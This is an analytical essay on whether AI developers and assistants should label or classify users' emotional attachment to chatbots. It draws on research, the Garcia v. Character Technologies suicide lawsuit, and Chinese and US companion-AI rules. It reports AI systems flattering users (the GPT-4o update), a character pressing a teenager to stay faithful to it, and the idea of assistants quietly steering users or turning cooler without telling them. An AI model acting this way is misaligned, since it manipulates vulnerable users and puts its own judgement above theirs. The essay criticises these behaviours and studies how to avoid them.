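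OpenAI uses its taxonomies to train the model and to measure its performance. If a taxonomy mistakenly treats a harmless preference as a warning sign, the model will learn to avoid replies that are merely friendly, and its score will rise. Nobody has shown that this has happened with emotional reliance, but if it had, it would not show in OpenAI's published scores. Detecting it would require someone to judge the conversations without using the taxonomy or, better still, evidence about how users are doing.

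Users may also learn to hide their attachment. Someone who is lectured about friendship whenever they say "I love our chats" can stop saying it or move to another app. Lai cites psychological research showing that people who feel their freedom has been restricted often look for ways around it, and one of the protesters wondered whether to get used to Google's Gemini instead. This makes concealment plausible, but no study cited here has measured it.

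If users do hide their feelings, the developer's classifier will detect less attachment and the training will seem to have worked, even though nothing in their lives has changed. Users in real trouble have the most to lose. Owen, for example, might once have told a character that he was failing his courses because of the role-play. If he expects a lecture, he may not mention it, and the assistant will have less chance to help.

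### The risk of relying on user ratings

Dropping attachment labels would not remove these problems, because a developer still has to reward some replies over others, and users' approval is an obvious guide. Sharma and colleagues studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential, meaning a risk of distorting the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

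Approval depended on whether users noticed a problem. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but well below average when they had acted on the AI's advice in ways that didn't reflect their values, and many of those who had acted expressed regret. A person who sends a harsh message the AI wrote may see the damage the same evening, but someone who slowly stops seeing friends may not connect this with any one conversation.

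These results don't show that users prefer replies that encourage attachment, because the researchers compared ratings by disempowerment potential, not by attachment. Users also rated whole conversations, and nobody knows how they would have rated different replies. Users don't always like flattery. When an update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively complimentary, many users complained, and OpenAI withdrew it after a week. But ratings may be much better at catching blatant flattery than harm that builds up slowly.

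Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, which scores replies during training in place of human raters. They wrote 360 conversations designed to elicit disempowering replies from an assistant, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to select the highest-scoring ones. Selecting from more replies did not change the share of disempowering ones much. This preference model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies, so general training of this kind may not be enough to prevent disempowering ones. Developers have good reason to train against such replies directly, provided that the labels distinguish harm from affection.

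### A label with separate fields

A single severity score groups together users who need different replies. Among conversations that Sharma and colleagues rated as showing moderate or severe reliance, most users had some support from other people but felt that it had gaps. For about a quarter, support from others had collapsed, and a smaller group still had plenty. Advice to talk to a friend might help users whose support has gaps, but those whose support has collapsed may have no friend to talk to, and those with plenty of support may already see friends often.

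A better label would keep these facts apart. It could have five fields:

| Field | What the labeller records |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | What the user wrote or did, without interpretation |
| Stated harm | Any damage or serious distress the user reports, and whether they connect it with the AI |
| Stated loss of control | Any failed attempt to stop or cut down |
| User's own view | Whether the user thinks the AI is good or bad for them, and why |
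| Context | Other people in their life, recent events, and signs of role-play or joking |

Labellers could enter "not enough evidence" in any field, as a separate answer from "no". If a scale starts at "none", labellers can easily give the same label to a user who never mentions work and one who says work is going well. A model trained on those labels may learn to treat a lack of evidence as a sign that nothing is wrong.

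The developer can then turn the fields into yes-or-no statements about replies, like those Mu and colleagues used. If the user states a harm, the grader checks whether the reply responds to that harm. If the user has tried to cut down and failed, it checks whether the reply offers help with what they were trying to do. If there isn't enough evidence of a problem, it checks whether the reply avoids suggesting one. A reply would never earn points for mentioning other people just because the user expressed affection.

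### One conversation labelled twice

Rafael, a hypothetical delivery driver, writes to his AI assistant at 1:30 in the morning. He says that talking to it is the best part of his day, and that his wife has gone to bed at nine since the baby was born. He had meant to stop at eleven, and had meant to the night before too. On Tuesday he nearly fell asleep at the wheel. Then he asks for another round of their film quiz.

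A labeller using a single scale might call this moderate attachment, because Rafael is affectionate and seems to value the assistant more than anything else in his day. If the preferred reply for that level resembles OpenAI's example, the grader will reward an assistant that thanks him, explains that it can't replace the people in his life, and encourages him to spend more time with his wife. That reply would be kind, but his wife is asleep, and it doesn't mention the near-accident with the van. It would score just as well if Rafael had never brought that up.

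With separate fields, the label looks like this:

| Field | Rafael's conversation |
|---|---|
| Observed behaviour | Calls the chats the best part of his day; is still chatting at 1:30 am and wants another quiz |
| Stated harm | Nearly fell asleep while driving; doesn't say whether the chats or the baby kept him awake |
| Stated loss of control | Stayed up past his own deadline two nights running; not enough evidence of a lasting problem |
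| User's own view | Enjoys the chats; not enough evidence of whether he thinks they are bad for him |
| Context | Has a new baby, a wife who goes to bed early, and a job that involves driving |

The grader would now reward a reply that takes the near-accident seriously, asks whether Rafael is driving in the morning, and offers to save the quiz for tomorrow. If he wants help stopping at eleven, the assistant can suggest ending the quiz after a fixed number of questions. The assistant can do all this without deciding whether he has an attachment bond.

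Developers could use variations of this conversation to test which rule a model has learned. In one, Rafael is affectionate but sleeps well and hasn't had any trouble driving. The best reply is probably the next question in the quiz. In another, he isn't affectionate and only writes, "Next round. Nearly crashed the van today, haven't slept properly since Sunday." The assistant should respond to the danger, even though his attachment score would be zero. A third variation has neither affection nor danger.

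A model that shows concern only when a conversation contains affectionate words would make the wrong choice in two of these four versions. It would get the original conversation and the fourth version right, so a developer who tested only those two would have no reason to suspect a problem.

The separate fields have drawbacks. Labellers will take longer to fill them in and may disagree about some of them, such as whether two late nights count as a failed attempt to stop. Some combinations will be so rare that developers will have to write examples. The fields also record only what users disclose, so they would still miss someone like Desmond, who sees nothing wrong with having dropped his friends.

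Developers would also need to find out which replies help, because a user may not contact anyone even when the assistant recommends other people as its developer intended. In one group of severely reliant users that Sharma and colleagues describe, some avoided other sources of support even though the AI had recommended them.

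## Should an assistant classify a user's attachment?

A developer can label thousands of training conversations without judging any particular customer. An assistant classifies a user when it, or a program that monitors it, decides that the person has an unhealthy attachment and treats them differently because of it. An assistant that offers to save Rafael's film quiz for tomorrow is only responding to the near-accident he mentioned. It would be classifying him if it recorded that he was too attached and was cooler towards him the next evening.

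### The case for classification

Supporters of classification can argue that attachment to an AI harms some users, that the company providing the AI sees signs other people don't, that early action helps, and that doing nothing is also a choice.

The harm is real for at least some people, such as the forum users who neglected their schoolwork for a chatbot. Vecchione, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Engagement-Optimized Care*, heard related worries from 18 Americans who used general-purpose chatbots for emotional support. Participants valued the help, but some described dependency, and some kept using the chatbots despite recognising the risks. It is less clear how often the attachment itself causes the harm. Several participants couldn't afford therapy, had moved away from their friends or didn't want to burden them, and the researchers point out that apparent overreliance may reflect a lack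 of other support.

Providers see things that others miss. Sharma and colleagues found evidence of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations with Claude, and some of those users may have told nobody else. A provider might even notice a change before the user does. Most people in Vecchione's study began with practical tasks and gradually started confiding. One wondered, "why do I feel so upset by this conversation?", and only then realised what had happened.

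Whether early action helps is much less certain. A developer could test this by randomly assigning flagged users to the usual replies or new ones and comparing how the two groups were doing months later. Loneliness fell slightly when Zhao and colleagues had people give up AI, which is mildly encouraging, but those people had agreed to stop. Vecchione and colleagues found that recognising their reliance rarely led participants to disengage. One participant had asked an online therapy service for a lower price and still couldn't afford it, so an assistant that suggested therapy would be recommending something they had already tried to get.

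Doing nothing is a choice, because the assistant has to reply somehow, and a developer who trains it on users' approval has already influenced what it will write. This is a reason to do something, but a developer can act without classifying users. For example, it can stop an assistant from pleading with people to stay when they say goodnight.

### What *Garcia v. Character Technologies* alleged

The best-known allegation that a company missed the signs is in Megan Garcia's October 2024 lawsuit against the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google. Her son, Sewell Setzer III, had died by suicide that February at age 14.

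The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised Garcia's account in an order of 21 May 2025, taking her allegations as true only to decide whether the case could proceed. In this account, Sewell started using the app in April 2023 and was addicted within a couple of months. He talked mainly to characters from *Game of Thrones*, and wrote in a journal that he couldn't go a single day without one of them. He spent more time alone in his bedroom, left the basketball team and did worse at school. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and disruptive mood disorder but didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In testimony to a Senate committee, Garcia (2025) added that Sewell had confided suicidal thoughts to the chatbot, and that the platform had no mechanism to protect him or notify an adult.

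If this is right, nobody had all the signs. The company had a record of his declarations of love and suicidal thoughts, his parents knew that he had left the team, and the therapist knew his symptoms. The case supports the premise that a provider sees signs that others don't. But the company could have acted on those signs without classifying his attachment. A child who mentions suicide needs help whatever he feels about the character, and a rule against romantic role-play with children requires knowing only the user's age.

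An attachment classifier might even have missed Sewell. He used invented names such as Daenero and role-played in some of the conversations the court quotes. A classifier that excluded role-play, as Sharma et al. and Nguyen et al. tried to do, could have treated his declarations of love as fiction.

The court allowed part of the case to continue. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that the judge treated the app as a product for claims about design defects, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in it. The judge also held that Garcia had properly alleged a duty to reduce the risk of harm or take sufficient precautions. A company could meet such a duty through age limits, crisis responses or a different design.

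In January 2026, the companies agreed to settle this lawsuit and several others. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the settlement or reopen the case. The court did not decide whether the allegations were true, and Fortune (2026) found no admission of liability in the filings. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October. Its chief executive blamed legal and regulatory difficulties, among others, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*.

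### Objections and replies

Critics can object that nobody has validated a measure of unhealthy attachment, so an assistant might classify people by the wrong standard. Supporters can reply that we don't need a validated disorder to notice that someone has stopped sleeping. That is true, but responding to lost sleep doesn't require a judgement about attachment. An assistant can help a user who stays up all night with a chatbot in the same way as one who stays up playing a video game.

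A false flag can also hurt the person who receives it, and if unhealthy attachment is rare, most flags may be false. Some people choose a chatbot because they are afraid of being judged. One of Vecchione's participants said, "I feel no shame or judgment when I am using this chatbot." If Ingrid's assistant told her that she might be relying on it too much, she could laugh it off or stop telling it about her garden. Supporters might prefer to hide the flag and make the assistant slightly more reserved. This would spare Ingrid the embarrassment, but she would notice only that the assistant had become less friendly, and she couldn't correct a judgement she didn't know about.

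Sharma and colleagues warn that an AI risks disempowering people if it "substitutes its own value judgments for the user's, however well-intentioned". The warning applies to Desmond, the retired man who dropped his friends for a companion and is happy with the result, although the paper was not about attachment labels. An assistant that quietly steered him back towards his friends would be deciding for him how much friendship matters. Supporters can fairly answer that good friends sometimes tell us we are making a mistake, but friends do this openly, so we can argue with them.

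The provider is not a clinician, and it has commercial reasons to flag too few users or too many. A company that sells companionship earns more from devoted users, so it may be reluctant to flag them. Fear of lawsuits may lead a company to flag too many, because a record of warnings could help its defence. One company can have both interests. ByteDance removed custom characters from its assistant Doubao as new Chinese rules took effect in July 2026, and directed users to Maoxiang, a companion app it also owns, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line*.

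Supporters might argue that bartenders, like assistants, aren't clinicians, yet we still expect them to refuse a drunk customer another whisky. The comparison is good, but a bartender who does this is responding to what is happening at the bar. He doesn't diagnose alcoholism or water down the customer's drinks for the rest of the year. Outside auditors could reduce the conflict of interest by checking a company's thresholds, but they would need an agreed standard.

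Most users also haven't agreed to any assessment. Someone who opens an assistant to plan a holiday and ends up discussing her divorce may not expect the company to draw conclusions about her mental health. Supporters can answer that companies already look for signs of suicide without asking first, but an emergency can justify that, and fondness for a chatbot isn't an emergency. A stored label could also last longer than the company's promises about it. Character.AI was looking for a buyer when it filed for bankruptcy, and whoever buys such a business may also acquire its records. A provider could meet this objection by assessing only people who ask for it.

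For adults, these objections currently outweigh the case for classification. There is little evidence that classification would help, and developers can do most of what would be useful without it.

### Children and teenagers

Some of the objections are weaker for children. Adults already make many decisions for them, and a 12-year-old is less able than a 40-year-old to judge how a relationship with a chatbot is harming them. A child's approval of the relationship should therefore carry less weight than Desmond's.

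That doesn't mean a company should classify children's attachments. Just Security cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors in which about a fifth preferred chatting only with AI to chatting with real people. A developer who treated this preference as a sign of unhealthy attachment would flag about one child in five without knowing which of them needed help.

Restrictions based on age avoid this problem because age is a fact that a company can check. OpenAI trains its models not to role-play romance with any teenager, and China bans virtual partners and relatives for all minors. Such rules will sometimes restrict a 17-year-old who would have been fine, and they will miss children who lie about their age. Just Security notes that Chinese children can register with an adult's phone number or identity number.

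A company needs much stronger evidence of harm before it alerts a parent than before it asks a child how school is going. If a child describes a plan to end his life, telling an adult may save him. But an alert about attachment could put a child in danger at home, as it could for the gay teenager in a hostile town who confides only in a chatbot, if his parents learned of his romantic attachment to a male character.

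### What the law requires

China came closest to making classification a legal duty. In December 2025, its internet regulator published draft rules for AI services that imitate a human personality and interact with users emotionally (Cyberspace Administration of China, *国家互联网信息办公室关于《人工智能拟人化互动服务管理暂行办法(征求意见稿)》公开征求意见的通知*, 2025). Article 11 would have required providers to assess users' emotions and degree of dependence while protecting their privacy, and to intervene if they found extreme emotions or addiction. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) described this as an instruction to analyse a user's state of mind.

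Five government agencies issued the final rules in April 2026, effective 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's complete Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), the rules no longer require providers to assess each user's emotions and dependence. But providers must be able to warn of excessive dependence. If they discover that a user is tending towards it, they must remind the user prominently, for example with a pop-up, that the content comes from an AI. Providers can't do this without some way of noticing dependence, yet the rules neither define it nor list its signs.

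Many of the other duties concern providers' conduct. Providers may not induce emotional dependence by excessively catering to users in ways that damage their real relationships. They may not aim to replace social contact, or prolong a conversation to stop a user from leaving. They also need separate consent before they train a model on sensitive personal information from users' chats, which affects any developer who wants to build attachment labels from real conversations.

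The rules also require a reminder about time after every two hours of continuous use. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists this among the duties towards users who show signs of dependence, but in the full text of the rules it applies to everyone. A provider can therefore comply by timing each user's session, without judging whether the user is dependent.

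Lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun interpret the rules narrowly. In *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界*, 段, 王 and colleagues (2026) write that the rules target improper manipulation of users, not emotional expression by an AI, and that providers must at least identify risks and respond to them. They also expect people who know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent, but they give no evidence for this. The pop-up will do little for someone like Joyce, who knew all along that her companion was an AI.

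American laws on companion chatbots, as Just Security describes them, don't require companies to judge users' attachment. California's SB 243 requires operators to disclose that the user is talking to an AI if a reasonable person might think otherwise. Operators must also have protocols to prevent chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must remind known minors every three hours to take a break. New York's law requires operators to detect suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and remind them that they are talking to a computer. The two laws require companies to assess only a user's age or risk of suicide.

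| Law | What calls for action | Must the provider judge attachment? |
|---|---|---|
| China, draft of December 2025 | Extreme emotions or addiction, found by assessing users | Yes |
| China, final rules, in force since 15 July 2026 | Excessive dependence that the provider discovers; two hours of continuous use; a crisis | To some extent, but without a definition |
| California, SB 243, signed in 2025 | Possible confusion with a human; suicide or self-harm; a known minor | No |
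| New York, S3008C, in force | Use of an AI companion; signs of suicidal thoughts | No |
| Oregon, SB 1546, and Washington, HB 2225, from January 2027 | Suicide, self-harm or sexual exploitation; manipulative tactics used on minors | No |

Working from the Chinese draft, 辛 (2026) argues in *价值嵌入与程序防御* that American law lets people decide how close they become to an AI and intervenes only in extreme situations such as suicide, whereas Chinese law treats users as vulnerable. Just Security calls for direct US regulation of emotional dependence, for adults as well as children, but acknowledges that "one person's harmless comfort is another's dependency." Regulators could avoid much of this difficulty by prohibiting designs that encourage dependence, since they can examine a design without deciding which users are dependent.

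董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the final rules for identifying vulnerable groups by a single standard, and propose adding users' mental condition. This could protect a severely depressed man of 35 whom age-based rules do not cover. But a company would first have to learn or infer that he was depressed, which raises the same objections about accuracy and consent.

Chinese companies have so far complied mainly by changing their products for everyone. Doubao and Alibaba's Qwen, the country's two largest AI apps, shut down their custom characters around the July deadline, after about ten days' notice. Some parents were relieved, but some users mourned characters they had modelled on dead relatives or partners. The companies avoided deciding who was dependent, but they took the characters away both from users who were fine and from those who may have been least able to cope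 with the loss.

### Four alternatives

A gentler change for everyone would remove manipulative behaviour and leave the rest of the service alone. The assistant would not make users feel guilty for leaving, suggest that nobody else understands them, or flatter them. In one exchange quoted in the Florida court's order, the character asks Sewell to stay faithful to her and not to entertain romantic interest from other women. A grader could reject that reply without knowing anything about the boy. Vecchione and colleagues would go further and hold companies accountable for the designs and incentives behind such replies, because reliance can build up over weeks even when no single message looks harmful.

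The developers' guidelines mostly take this approach. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, the assistant should support people's ties to others and avoid language that could contribute to isolation or emotional reliance. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct the company wants from Claude, accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. When someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude can do this for anyone, but to decide what a particular user would endorse on reflection, it has to make a judgement about that user. Desmond would say he endorses his reliance completely.

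Rules that apply to every user would do little for Owen, who stays up until four in the morning for stories that may contain no guilt or flattery. They would also miss a person who can't cope without an assistant, even if the assistant behaves well. Patience and constant availability can encourage dependence, but they are also good reasons to use an assistant.

A second option is to respond only when a user reports harm or loss of control, as the label with separate fields would allow. Rafael's near-accident and a child's suicidal thoughts would both qualify. Users are unlikely to resent a response to something they have just said, and they can correct any misunderstanding. However, this help comes only after something has gone wrong, and only to people who mention it, which Desmond wouldn't do because he thinks nothing is wrong.

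The assistant could also ask users about their lives. "How have you been sleeping?" is a better question than "Are you too attached to me?" because people usually know how they slept. Milton and colleagues found that even young adults who called themselves dependent on AI mostly rejected statements about emotional dependence, so a direct question about attachment may reveal little. If the assistant asks only the people it suspects, it has already classified them, so a developer could instead let anyone turn on a monthly check-in or ask everyone a few simple questions. Some users would still lie, and others wouldn't yet have noticed a change.

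Tools that users control leave the decision to them, so nobody has to prove that a user is addicted before offering one. Rafael could set the app to close at eleven, and someone who finds a companion too affectionate could choose a plainer style. Owen, who always reinstalls the app within a day of deleting it, might want a lock that he can't undo for a week. However, people who see no problem won't use such tools, and Owen could still open a rival app.

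### Responding in steps

Nguyen and colleagues argue for interventions that become stronger as signs of overreliance recur and appear together. But repetition alone is a poor reason for concern, since someone can tell an assistant about their garden hundreds of times without being harmed. The strength of the response should depend on the evidence of harm, not on how much affection the user expresses.

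Together, the four alternatives cover more people than any one would alone. Everyone would get an assistant that doesn't manipulate them, along with tools for limiting their own use. If a user mentioned a problem, the assistant would ask about it and offer practical help. If the problem continued and the user connected it with the AI, the assistant could discuss that connection openly. If the user were in immediate danger, the assistant would direct them to emergency help, and if the user were a child, the company might also contact an adult. Mistakes would do more harm at each successive step, so each step needs better evidence than the one before.

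Owen would notice nothing unusual at first. If he mentioned that he had failed a course, the assistant could step out of the story and ask what happened. If he answered that he had been role-playing until four again and had already tried to stop, the assistant could ask whether he still wanted to stop, and offer the week-long lock. It would be acting on what Owen had said, and he could refuse.

The assistant would offer Joyce sympathy in the week after the update, and perhaps ask who was with her. It would not intervene with Desmond, because he reports no problem. But if he ever asked whether dropping his friends had been a mistake, the assistant should answer honestly, even if he would rather hear that he was right.
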